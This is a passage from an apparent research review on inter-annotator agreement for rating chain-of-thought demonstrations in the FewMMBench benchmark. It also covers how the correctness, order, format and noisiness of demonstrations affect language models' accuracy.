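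The same assumptions allow an estimate of how the votes fell. Observed agreement of 0.88 means that the annotators split two to one on about 79 of the 450 demonstrations. For the share of individual "true" verdicts to equal the share of answers accepted by majority vote, the splits must divide equally, with about 40 among the 370 accepted answers and 40 among the 80 rejected ones. Annotators would then have disagreed on about one in nine accepted answers and half of the rejected ones. These numbers are sensitive to the assumed share of "true" verdicts, but the annotators probably agreed that most demonstrations were fine and often disagreed about which were not.

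Kappa also depends heavily on how lopsided the verdicts are. If half of them had been "true" and half "false", the same raw agreement of 88% would have given a kappa of 0.77. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) tested this effect in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, where more than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could estimate how much agreement came from guessing. Raw agreement was 0.69 both when the bars were evenly divided between categories and when 99% belonged to one category, but kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04.

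On average, kappa and alpha (a related figure) were more than 30 points below the true reliability, while raw agreement was 13 points above it. Zhao and colleagues think kappa and alpha were too low because the chance correction is right only for people who guess as much as possible, whereas real annotators guess reluctantly and mainly on hard items. They ask for replications, and judging bars is far simpler than judging arguments. Still, a kappa of 0.60 on verdicts that are 82% "true" does not prove that the annotators were careless, and it is much easier to interpret when reported with the raw agreement.

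### Agreement on the quality of the reasoning

Fleiss' kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5, so it suits yes-or-no verdicts better than ratings. For reasoning quality, Dogan and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares amounts of disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item. Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole set, regardless of item. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. In the interval form of alpha, it is the squared difference, so the disagreement between a 1 and a 5 is sixteen times that between a 4 and a 5. In the ordinal form, it depends on how many ratings lie between the two scores. Dogan and colleagues report an alpha of 0.49 without naming the form.

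An alpha of 0.49 means that two annotators' ratings of the same demonstration differed about half as much as two ratings picked at random. This is low, since some methodologists recommend at least 0.67 or 0.80. But alpha measures agreement between individual annotators. The scores behind the mean of 4.01 each average three annotators' ratings, so some of the individual errors cancel out.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that researchers who use averaged ratings should report the reliability of the averages as well. One way to estimate it is the Spearman-Brown formula. If *r* is the reliability of one annotator, the reliability of the mean of *k* annotators is:

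R = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.49 and *k* = 3, the formula gives 1.47/1.98 ≈ 0.74. It would give more than 0.80 with five annotators and more than 0.90 with ten.

The formula has worked well in practice. Wong and Paritosh twice repeated a well-known exercise in which 13 people rate the similarity of 353 pairs of words, using new annotators each time. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.57 for single ratings and 0.94 for averages of 13. Using just two ratings per pair, the formula closely predicted how agreement rose as more ratings were averaged.

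Using the Spearman-Brown formula here depends on several assumptions. It applies to the intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variance in ratings comes from real differences between items. The interval form of alpha is close to this correlation when annotators are interchangeable, but other forms may not be. The annotators must also make their errors independently. If all three give higher scores for fluent wording, averaging preserves that error and the formula's reliability estimate is too high. Finally, the formula is for means. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes, so it cannot convert the kappa of 0.60 for correctness into a figure for the majority verdict.

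An alpha of 0.74 is respectable for comparing groups of demonstrations but poor for judging a single one. If it is the interval version of alpha, the mean of three scores has a standard error of 0.4 to 0.5 points, depending on whether the reported standard deviation of 1.05 describes single ratings or averages. A demonstration that averaged 3.7 could easily have averaged 4.3 with three other annotators. Many demonstrations near the cutoff of 4 may therefore be on the wrong side of it, but this is much less likely for those near 2.

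### Agreement in other studies

Researchers who rate reasoning have reported very different levels of agreement.

| Study | What annotators judged | Annotators | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogan and colleagues | Correctness of 450 demonstrations | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.60 |
| Dogan and colleagues | Reasoning quality of the same 450 | 3 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.49 |
| Lee and colleagues | Eight qualities of 100 rationales | 3 | Mean Fleiss' kappa 0.56 |
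| Liu and colleagues | Four qualities of 200 reasoning chains | 3 | Cohen's kappa 0.87 |
| *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* | Four qualities of single steps | 8 | Varied widely |

The agreement figures in the last column are not directly comparable, because the studies use different statistics and scales, and the chance correction depends on how varied the material is. Dogan and colleagues' agreement looks ordinary beside that of Lee and colleagues, who trained their annotators with worked examples.

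The kappa of 0.87 is hard to interpret. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators and one scale, but Liu and colleagues had three annotators and four scales, and they do not explain how they got a single number. It is also surprisingly high for scores so close to the top of the scale, with a mean of 4.9 for relevance. If the only relevance scores were 4s and 5s, 90% must have been 5s, which makes chance agreement 82%. A kappa of 0.87 would then require raw agreement of almost 98%, so the three annotators could have disagreed on only about 7 of the 200 chains. That is possible if the few weaker chains were obviously weaker. A weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, could also have been this high with less exact agreement.

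Agreement among the eight annotators in *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* varied widely, even on whether the arithmetic was right. Arithmetic leaves little room for taste, so different styles of reasoning are unlikely to fully explain the variation. Some annotators may have checked the calculations less carefully, or marked a correct calculation as wrong because it used a wrong number from an earlier step.

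A single overall figure can also hide poor agreement where it matters most. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, had a language model sort reasoning steps into 17 categories and compared its labels with experts' labels. Kappa was 0.81 when they pooled all the labels but 0.59 when they gave each category equal weight, mainly because agreement was weaker in the rare categories. In a collection of mostly sound demonstrations, the faulty ones are the rare category. Researchers who want to know whether annotators can recognise a bad demonstration should therefore report agreement on the faulty ones separately, for instance by giving how often a second annotator confirmed a "false" verdict.

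### Annotators can agree and be wrong

Even perfect agreement among annotators would not show that their scores are right. If three annotators all overlook the same false step and give the rationale a 5, they agree completely. They could also agree because they all rated the rationale's clarity when the researchers wanted them to rate its validity.

Zhao and colleagues could measure how often two people agreed on a wrong answer because they knew the true lengths of their bars. In the hardest condition, where the two longest bars differed by a single pixel, two people gave the same answer 52% of the time. They gave the same wrong answer in about 19% of all pairs, so more than a third of the agreement was on a wrong answer. In the easiest condition, they gave the same wrong answer in about 1% of pairs. These people were guessing independently, and annotators who share a bias can agree on wrong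 answers much more often.

Better instructions usually raise agreement. In one of the collections that Howcroft and Rieser analysed, annotators with more detailed instructions agreed more about the same texts. Ratings also become more accurate if the instructions direct attention to the right things. But if the instructions leave out something important, such as whether the rationale matches the image, annotators may overlook it more consistently than before.

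Checking the accuracy of ratings requires a standard outside them. For correctness, *FewMMBench* has an answer key. Dogan and colleagues inserted the right label wherever their model had answered wrongly, so nearly all of the final answers should match the key, yet the annotators did not accept 17.8% of them. The key may contain mistakes, some wrong answers may have survived the correction, or the annotators may have been wrong. Comparing the 80 disputed answers with the key one by one would distinguish between these explanations, which a higher kappa would not do.

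Reasoning quality has no answer key. Researchers can approximate one by planting known errors in some rationales and counting how many the annotators catch, or by having specialists work through a small set in detail. Both methods test whether people find faults in reasoning, but neither these tests nor agreement among annotators shows whether those faults affect a model.

### What noise does to correlations

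Low agreement causes trouble when researchers want to know whether better-rated demonstrations lead to higher accuracy. Random errors in either measurement weaken the correlation between them. If the errors are independent, the expected correlation is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. Suppose that the true correlation between reasoning quality and a model's accuracy is 0.50, and that accuracy is measured without error. Researchers should then expect to observe a correlation of 0.35 with one annotator (reliability 0.49) and 0.43 with the mean of three annotators (reliability 0.74).

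Measurements of accuracy contain errors too, because a model's success on a few queries is partly luck. If the reliability of these measurements were 0.50, the expected correlation would fall to 0.30. With a sample of 50 demonstrations, the 95% interval around 0.30 runs from 0.02 to 0.53, so many studies of that size would not produce a statistically significant correlation. Researchers might then conclude that the quality of demonstrations makes no difference to the model, even though their ratings were too noisy and too few to detect a substantial effect.

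The same caution applies to Lee and colleagues' finding that fluency differed little between rationales with right and wrong answers. The gaps in coherence, readability and logicality were statistically significant or borderline. But with only 22 wrong answers and moderate agreement between annotators, the study could have missed a modest difference in fluency.

A narrow range of scores also weakens the correlation between demonstration quality and accuracy. If almost every demonstration scores 4.5 or more, the correlation will be close to zero even if bad demonstrations do great harm, because the sample contains so few of them. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of quality needs to include poor demonstrations on purpose.

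A weak correlation can still be useful. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* simulates a scorer that helps select chains of reasoning, with scores that correlate to a chosen degree with simulated human judgments. Without the scorer, the selected chain was good 19% of the time. With a correlation of 0.15 this rose to 26%, and with 0.50 to 48%. Ratings that are weak evidence about any single demonstration could therefore still improve a large collection, provided that the annotators are rating the qualities that help the model.

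## From the quality of one demonstration to the quality of a prompt

Annotators score demonstrations one at a time, but the models tested on *FewMMBench* read four or eight together, along with an instruction and a query. The conclusion Dogan and colleagues draw from their ratings fails if most prompts contain a bad demonstration even though most demonstrations are good. It also fails if good demonstrations can form a prompt that works badly.

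### How many prompts contain only good demonstrations

If a share *p* of demonstrations is correct and errors are independent, the chance that all *k* demonstrations in a prompt are correct is *p*ᵏ. With *p* = 0.822 and four demonstrations, this is 0.822⁴, or about 0.46.

| Standard for a good demonstration | Share that meet it | All 4 meet it | All 8 meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accepted the final answer | 82.2% | 46% | 21% |
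| Reasoning score of 4 or higher | 66.2% | 19% | 4% |

More than half of 4-shot prompts, and about four in five 8-shot prompts, would contain at least one answer that the annotators did not accept. An 8-shot prompt would contain 1.4 such answers on average.

These figures are too pessimistic if the annotators rejected some right answers, which is possible because nearly all the answers should match the key. If half of the rejected answers were right, 91.1% of demonstrations would be correct, and 69% of 4-shot and 47% of 8-shot prompts would contain no wrong answers. A single wrong answer may also do little harm. Zhang and colleagues found that one or two wrong demonstrations out of eight did not lower GPT-3's overall accuracy. Even if all the rejected answers were wrong, only 16% of 8-shot prompts would contain more than two wrong answers, assuming independent errors.

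### When errors cluster

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model that gets one question wrong tends to get similar questions wrong. Zhang and colleagues sorted the 600 MultiArith questions into eight clusters of similar questions. GPT-3's error rate was 21.3% overall but 52.3% in the worst cluster. For a query from that cluster, a program that looks for demonstrations similar to the query will often pick several with the same mistake.

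This happened with a query about a chef who has cooked 8 of 15 potatoes. The similar demonstrations included the faulty one about 13 potatoes and another like it, and GPT-3 again added the time already spent. With randomly chosen demonstrations it answered correctly, although one of those was also wrong in a different way. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3 still failed on 46.9% of the 128 questions it had got wrong without demonstrations when given similar ones, and on 25.8% when given random ones.

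To see how clustering affects the calculation, suppose that a fifth of queries are hard and only half of their demonstrations are correct. If 90.25% of the demonstrations for the other queries are correct, the overall share is still 82.2%.

| | Independent errors | Clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4-shot prompts with no wrong answer | 46% | 54% |
| 8-shot prompts with no wrong answer | 21% | 35% |
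| 8-shot prompts with four or more wrong answers | 4% | 13% |

Clustering produces more prompts that are entirely correct, but also more that are mostly wrong. For the hard queries, where a model probably needs help most, half the demonstrations in the average 8-shot prompt are wrong, and only one prompt in 256 is entirely correct.

Dogan and colleagues gave each query the eight demonstrations most similar to it in image and text, so errors in the demonstrations probably cluster within prompts. Their 450 ratings cannot show how strongly, because they sampled the rated demonstrations individually, not as whole prompts. They also tried randomly chosen demonstrations, but without rationales, so the benchmark does not test whether more varied rationales would have worked better.

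Similar demonstrations can also help. When Zhang and colleagues used rationales from human-annotated training data, similar demonstrations beat random ones by 48.0% to 47.6% on GSM8K and by 39.7% to 36.2% on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. *Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought* (2024) reports that demonstrations generated by another method worked better when they all came from the same cluster as the query. Similarity may therefore help when the rationales are sound and hurt when they share a mistake.

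### What ratings of single demonstrations leave out

Even if every demonstration were correct, a prompt has other features that can change a model's accuracy. Annotators who judge one demonstration at a time either cannot see these features or have no reason to mark them down:

- the wording of the instruction
- the order of the demonstrations
- their number
- their similarity to the query
- their variety
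- the length of the rationales and of the whole prompt
- the format, including labels, punctuation and the form of the answer
- how well the rationales match the model's own way of writing

Researchers have tested several of these features by changing one and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Most of the best-known experiments used models from 2019 to 2023.

Kojima and colleagues tested alternatives to the instruction "Let's think step by step" on MultiArith, without demonstrations. Accuracy was 78.7% with the original, 57.5% with "Let's think" and 45.7% with "The answer is after the proof."

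In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested how the order of demonstrations affects accuracy. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models four labelled film-review phrases, in all 24 possible orders, and asked them to classify other phrases as positive or negative. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is no better than guessing. With most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly every query the same label. A good order for one model was often bad for another. For example, one order scored 88.7% with a GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion parameters and 51.6% with the next smaller GPT-2 model.

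These demonstrations had no rationales. In their chain-of-thought experiments, Wei and colleagues found that the order of demonstrations made little difference except in coin-flip puzzles. They suggest that several demonstrations in a row with the same answer bias a model towards that answer. *FewMMBench* could have the same problem, since its questions have only two to four options.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the demonstrations and their order the same and changed only the prompt's format, such as capital letters, spacing, and the punctuation between a label and its text. For each of 53 tasks, they tried ten formats and subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Formats that worked well for one model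 often did not work well for another, so the choice of format could also change which of two models scored higher.

In *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022) compared sets of eight demonstrations on GSM8K that differed in the length of their rationales. GPT-3 got 49.7% of the problems right with a random set, whose rationales averaged 2.8 steps, and 55.4% with the set that had the most steps, nine on average. Both sets came from the same human-annotated training data, so annotators might well have rated them equally, or preferred the random set for being more concise.

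Fu and colleagues compared eight demonstrations of nine steps with 24 demonstrations of three steps to check whether the total amount of reasoning explained the gain. Both prompts had 72 steps, but the first scored 58.5% and the second 51%. Changing "Q:" to "Question:" also raised the score by 4 points. These comparisons used only 200 questions, so a 4-point gain is eight questions and could be luck. The advantage of long rationales did not appear in smaller models.

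The results of *FewMMBench* depend heavily on the number of demonstrations. Adding rationales to four similar demonstrations lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.4 points across the 26 models that Dogan and colleagues tested, and ten models did slightly better with the rationales. Going from four demonstrations with rationales to eight lowered accuracy by an average of 5.2 points. Accuracy fell in 25 of the 26 models, and InternVL2.5-4B dropped from 70.1% to 46.0%.

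Dogan and colleagues found that rationales did almost no harm with four demonstrations but did more with eight. The demonstrations came from the same collection each time, so their average rating cannot explain the difference. Eight demonstrations are more likely than four to include a wrong one, and they make a much longer prompt with more images. Dogan and colleagues suggest that extra demonstrations in general may add noise or distract from the relevant information. If so, the prompt is at least partly responsible for the harm, because a shorter one would have worked better.

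Models may do better with rationales written in their own style, but *FewMMBench* gives only weak evidence for this. Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct wrote the rationales that all 26 models used. With four demonstrations, the rationales raised its own accuracy by 0.6 points, while the average model lost 0.4 points. However, some other models gained as much as Qwen or more. Human ratings cannot measure how well a rationale suits a particular model, because each demonstration gets one score regardless of which model will use it.

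### Good demonstrations for the wrong query

Kojima and colleagues took worked examples from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and tested them as demonstrations for two sets of mathematics problems, AQuA and MultiArith. AQuA problems are also multiple choice, while MultiArith problems require a number.

| Prompt | AQuA | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| Query only | 22.4 | 17.7 |
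| Common-sense demonstrations with rationales | 31.9 | 27.0 |
| The task's usual demonstrations with rationales | 39.0 | 88.2 |

The borrowed demonstrations gave 57% of the usual ones' improvement on AQuA but only 13% on MultiArith. Kojima and colleagues take this as evidence that models mostly use demonstrations to infer the format of the answer. The evidence is limited, because the borrowed demonstrations raised accuracy by almost the same number of percentage points on both tasks (9.5 and 9.3), and the tasks differ in more than their answer format.

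An annotator who rated these demonstrations without seeing the query would give them the same scores whatever the query was. Yet in the experiment, accuracy on MultiArith was 61 points lower with these demonstrations than with arithmetic ones.

Fu and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind on MathQA, another set of mathematics problems. OpenAI's Codex model got 29.3% right with the eight demonstrations that Wei and colleagues had written by hand for general use. It got 40.5% right with eight random demonstrations from MathQA's training data, even though Fu and colleagues describe those annotations as much noisier than the ones in their other datasets. Annotators would probably have preferred the hand-written set.

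### How sensitive current models are

Developers now train models to follow instructions in many forms, which should make small changes to a prompt matter less. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, concludes that later models may not need carefully written demonstrations but can still be sensitive to phrasing and the requested output format. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still treats prompt sensitivity as well documented, although much of the evidence it reviews comes from older models.

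The effect of order is much smaller than in 2021. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5 nano, with ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 points across orders of the same demonstrations and 2.3 points across different sets. A standard deviation of 2.0 points typically means a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of demonstrations.

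Some of this variation is chance, since each prompt's score comes from only 500 questions. But orders that did well on one set of questions also tended to do well on new questions from the same dataset, so part of the effect is real. The best order for GSM8K was no better than average on MATH, and vice versa.

Some of the sensitivity to prompt wording in earlier studies may come from how researchers graded the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 differently worded templates. A common way to grade multiple-choice questions is to count the option to which a model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Gemma-2's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% under this method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was 0.5 points when the model wrote out its answers and another model judged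 whether they matched the key.

Human checks supported the model judge. Annotators marked answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, and for 73% of the questions all 12 templates led to the same verdict. For the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, so individual answers can change even when the average is stable. Careful grading by fixed rules also worked on MATH, where the program recognised equivalent expressions and accuracy varied as little as with a model judge.

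Sclar et al. and Lu et al. graded by comparing the probabilities of possible answers, so the largest effects they found may be partly due to this grading method. However, Hua et al. did not vary the demonstrations or their order, and demonstrations could reduce the problem by showing the model what form of answer to give. Li et al. still found that order had an effect on mathematics problems for which models wrote out their answers.

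Grading may also be a problem in *FewMMBench*. A program searches each response for the chosen option, and Dogan and colleagues acknowledge that it can misread unexpected responses. They also ranked the options by the probability the model assigned to each, but their main comparison with this method covers only prompts without rationales.

Difficult questions can reveal a sensitivity to format that doesn't show on easier ones. According to *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), another recent study found that most closed models lose little or no accuracy when answering in a structured format such as JSON. But when *Capacity, Not Format* tested Claude Opus 4.7 on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the model scored 5.3 points lower with a structured format. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the drop amounts to fewer than two of them.

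The baseline prompt matters too, because the effect of chain of thought is measured as a difference between two prompts. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) measured how often a change of wording reversed which of two models gained more. Rewording the request in the baseline prompt reversed the order for 13.2% of pairs on GSM8K and 9.3% on MATH-500, while rewording the phrase that triggers the reasoning reversed it for less than 2% on either. A researcher who checks only the prompt with rationales may therefore overlook the prompt whose wording affects the comparison more.

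Recent models are less sensitive to the prompt than those of 2021, but the models in *FewMMBench* are not the most robust. They have between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues found that smaller models tended to vary more. Such models' scores often differ by a few points between two prompts, so a difference of that size needs replication with other orders and formats before anyone can attribute it to the models alone.

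### Two failures and one success

Wei and colleagues report that how hard a task looks for a language model can depend on who writes the demonstrations. In preliminary experiments, they tried to use chain of thought to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two co-authors could not write a prompt that worked, despite their best attempts, but a third wrote one with which the model solved the task perfectly. Wei and colleagues do not name the model, and they present the difference as a matter of prompt engineering.

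Reversing five items is easy for a person, so the two unsuccessful authors probably wrote correct, readable rationales that annotators would have rated highly. If the third author had not tried, the high ratings and repeated failures would have looked like good evidence of a model limit, but that conclusion would have been wrong.

One success is enough to show that a model can do a task, but a failure is evidence only against the prompt used. If a share *f* of sensible prompts would work, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When a third of them work, two attempts will both fail 44% of the time. It would take 29 failures in a row to rule out, with 95% confidence, that at least one in ten works.

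Those attempts would have to differ from one another. *FewMMBench* contains thousands of prompts, but one model wrote all the rationales, one rule selected the demonstrations, and the wording came from three templates. If something in that process does not suit the models, it will affect all the prompts, so they count as only a few independent attempts.

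## Whether demonstrations that people rate highly help models more

Accurate ratings of demonstrations help explain a model's accuracy only if models do better with the demonstrations that people prefer. Researchers have tested this by deliberately damaging demonstrations, or replacing them with better ones, and measuring how accuracy changed. They did not have annotators score the altered demonstrations, so the human ratings given below are estimates based on the rubrics described earlier.

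### Invalid reasoning

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote existing demonstrations by hand so that the reasoning no longer led to the answer. They kept the steps that repeat facts from the question and replaced the rest. In one question, Leah had 32 chocolates, her sister had 42, and together they ate 35. The valid rationale adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one calculates that the sister had 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts a 6 that appears nowhere in the question, which also gives 39.

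All eight arithmetic demonstrations had invalid reasoning of this kind, and seven of them still ended with the right answer. The researchers tested them with OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on 800 questions from GSM8K. Accuracy was 15.4% with demonstrations that had no rationales, 48.5% with valid rationales and 39.5% with invalid ones. In a similar test on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require combining facts, the model scored 20.6, 45.2 and 39.4, in the same order, on a measure of overlap with the right answer.

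Wang, Min and colleagues summarise this as keeping over 80–90% of the performance. On GSM8K, 39.5 is 81% of 48.5, but the model gets some of that score without any rationales. The share of the *gain* that survived is smaller:

(39.5 − 15.4) / (48.5 − 15.4) ≈ 73%

On Bamboogle it was 76%.

The model did not copy the invalid reasoning. When it answered correctly, its own steps were almost always valid. Kojima and colleagues got 40.7% from the same model on GSM8K with no demonstrations, only the sentence "Let's think step by step". The invalid demonstrations did about as well as that sentence, and the valid ones did about eight points better. The two studies used different samples of questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the gain came from getting the model to write out steps it could already produce.

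Validity still mattered for this model. On 196 of the 800 questions, only one of the two prompts led to the right answer. The prompt with valid rationales did so on 134 of them and the prompt with invalid rationales on 62. If validity had made no difference, the split would have been close to 98 each, and a ratio of two to one is very unlikely to be chance. Wang, Min and colleagues nonetheless cite the 62 as further evidence that validity and accuracy are only weakly connected.

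### Relevance and order

Other kinds of damage did more harm. Wang, Min and colleagues split each rationale into "bridging objects" (its numbers and equations) and the wording around them. They made each part irrelevant to the question or put it in the wrong order. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K questions that each of three models answered correctly.

| Rationales in the demonstrations | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | Flan-PaLM |
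|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 15.2 | 21.8 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 54.5 | 63.8 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 | 51.5 | 64.4 |
| Numbers in the wrong order | 35.8 | 50.4 | 65.8 |
| Wording from a different problem | 32.8 | 51.8 | 64.9 |
| Numbers that are not in the question | 27.5 | 47.2 | 64.6 |
| Wording in the wrong order | 25.8 | 41.9 | 63.9 |
| Numbers and wording in the wrong order | 23.1 | 31.0 | 64.2 |
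| Numbers and wording both irrelevant | 11.0 | 16.2 | 64.5 |

When the numbers and wording in the rationales were both irrelevant to the question, text-davinci-002 did worse than with no rationales. The researchers read 20 of its responses and found that 15 had reasoning unrelated to the query, often about stock subjects such as cats and dogs. The model had apparently learned that a rationale need not be about its question. But changing the numbers also changed the final answers in the demonstrations, so wrong answers may explain part of the drop.

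These results make it hard to predict accuracy from ratings. A strict annotator who scored logic would probably give 1 or 2 to most of the damaged rationales, although accuracy with text-davinci-002 ranged from 11.0% to 39.5%. An annotator might even rate some less helpful rationales above more helpful ones. The rationale with the wrong numbers says that Leah had 19 chocolates and her sister 31, that they had 50 in total, and that 21 were left after they ate 29. Its arithmetic is correct and it could score 5 for coherence, but rationales like it lowered accuracy more than those with invalid reasoning, such as the one that subtracts an unexplained 6. A separate score for relevance, like the one Liu and colleagues used, would have predicted this model's accuracy better.

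Flan-PaLM scored between 63.8% and 65.8% with every kind of rationale, so human ratings would not have predicted differences in its scores. Google had already trained it on arithmetic problems with written-out reasoning. It still needed the demonstrations to make it write out steps, since it scored only 21.8% without rationales, but their content made no clear difference.

Later chat models gave similar results. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (Wang, Yue and Sun, 2023) studied whether models abandon correct answers when someone argues against them. It also checked whether the models had learned their reasoning from the demonstrations, using the same invalid arithmetic rationales. ChatGPT got 77.3% of GSM8K questions right with valid demonstrations and 79.2% with invalid ones. GPT-4 scored 89.8% and 89.5%. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, ChatGPT scored 76.8% and 74.3%, even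 though the invalid demonstrations for that dataset argued for wrong answers. ChatGPT's differences are about ten questions on each dataset, which could easily be luck.

### When the parts do not match

Sound rationales and correct answers can greatly reduce a model's accuracy if they are paired with the wrong questions. Zhang and colleagues took the hand-written demonstrations for MultiArith and shuffled one part at a time. With the original demonstrations, text-davinci-002 scored 91.7%. Accuracy fell to 73.8% when they shuffled the questions, 43.8% when they shuffled the rationales, and 17.0% when they shuffled the answers, which is about what Kojima and colleagues got from the question alone.

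In the prompt with shuffled answers, each rationale leads to one number, but the demonstration gives a different one as the answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this can teach a model to predict answers without any basis. They found the same fault in a demonstration that GPT-3 had written. The rationale, about a bake sale, sets up an equation, stops before solving it, and gives 29 as the answer. When the model then tried to solve the problem about 13 potatoes, it copied the numbers from a different potato problem, set up an equation but did not solve it, and answered 72 minutes.

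Human ratings would have revealed this problem in advance. Annotators would mark nearly all the shuffled answers as wrong, and anyone who read a whole demonstration would notice that the answer did not follow from the reasoning.

### False steps that models copy

In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) provide the strongest evidence that bad rationales do harm. They added steps to valid rationales without changing the question, the answer or the original steps. Some of the added steps were relevant but false, and others were true but irrelevant, such as the fact that Earth has five oceans.

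One of their tasks was addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. A valid rationale had eight steps, and the researchers damaged it by adding two, four or six more. They used three demonstrations and ran each of 300 questions five times. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy without demonstrations, with clean ones, and with the most heavily damaged ones.

| Task | No demonstrations | Clean | Many irrelevant steps | Many false steps |
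|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in base 9 | 7.2 | 46.4 | 26.6 | 6.0 |
| Addition in base 11 | 5.5 | 23.9 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Turning commands into symbols | 8.8 | 32.7 | 23.0 | 22.7 |
| Working out family relations | 40.0 | 45.7 | 41.4 | 28.3 |

In base 9, two false steps per rationale halved accuracy, from 46.4% to 23.2%. With six, the model did slightly worse than with no demonstrations. All these demonstrations would still get a perfect correctness score, because every final answer is right. Irrelevant steps would also get a perfect score for factual accuracy, although six per rationale lowered the model's accuracy by nearly 20 points.

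As the number of demonstrations increased from one to five, accuracy in base 9 rose from 24.8% to 50.5% with clean demonstrations but fell from 11.3% to 5.7% with heavily damaged ones. Including one clean demonstration alongside the noisy ones raised accuracy from 6.0% to 30.7%. Accuracy reached 48.4% when the model first rewrote the noisy rationales using the clean one as a guide.

Zhou and colleagues also repeated the shuffling experiment and found a smaller effect than Zhang and colleagues had. In base 9, accuracy fell from 46.4% to 34.5% when they shuffled the rationales and to 35.7% when they shuffled the answers. The effect may be smaller because their rationales end by stating the answer, so shuffling the separate answer lines left the correct answers in the prompt.

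### What explains the different results

Invalid rationales made almost no difference to ChatGPT's performance on GSM8K, but false steps severely hurt GPT-3.5's performance on base-9 problems. All the demonstrations were faulty in both experiments, so the share of faulty demonstrations cannot explain the difference.

The main difference is probably how much the model relied on the demonstrations to show it a method. Grade-school word problems are common in training data, and models of that time could solve many of them when simply asked to reason. Base-9 addition is much rarer, and GPT-3.5 got 7.2% of those problems right without demonstrations, so most of its success with clean demonstrations must have come from their content.

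This also explains why a stronger model is not always safer. Google's Gemini-Pro improved from 12.7% to 88.0% in base 9 when it saw clean demonstrations, a much larger gain than GPT-3.5's, but dropped to 21.2% when each rationale contained four false steps. Gemini-Pro learned the method from the prompt better, so a wrong prompt could lower its score more.

Dependence on the demonstrations doesn't explain everything. Compared with no demonstrations, clean ones raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on family relations by only 5.7 points, while heavily damaged ones lowered it by 11.7 points. The false steps caused the model to miss questions it could otherwise have answered.

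The kind of error probably also matters. The invalid rationales about Leah's chocolates don't contain a consistent wrong method that a model could apply to a new problem. A false step in base-9 addition, such as "5 + 9 = 14" in the middle of a correct calculation, looks like part of the procedure. The faulty potato demonstrations that misled GPT-3 also shared a reusable mistake, which was adding time the chef had already spent.

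The effect of faulty demonstrations also depends on how many there are. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave openly available models, including LLaMA3.1-8B, demonstrations with either a false answer after a correct rationale or a correct answer after a rationale containing errors, such as plus signs in place of minus signs. With four or five demonstrations, neither fault made much difference. With 40, either one cut accuracy by about half on GSM8K and on a set of questions about dates. Yang and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on what they learned in training when there are few demonstrations, and increasingly on the prompt as the number grows.

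The pattern was different for coin-flip puzzles, which have only two possible answers. False rationales had little effect even in large numbers, but accuracy fell fastest when the answers were false. The researchers had swapped every "yes" and "no", and the model learned to swap them too. *FewMMBench* also has few options per question, but its wrong answers presumably don't follow a consistent rule that a model could learn.

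Wrong demonstrations also do less harm when the questions in the demonstrations are diverse. Zhang and colleagues found that, with diverse questions, accuracy on MultiArith did not fall significantly even when half the demonstrations were wrong. Accuracy fell more when all the demonstrations resembled the query. *FewMMBench* chooses demonstrations for their similarity to the query, so the models it tests are less protected from wrong ones.

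### Better and worse demonstrations for recent models

Most of these experiments used models from 2022 to 2024. Cheng and colleagues asked whether the content of demonstrations still matters for newer models. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, LLaMA3 models with 1 to 70 billion, and several others on the full test sets of GSM8K and MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems.

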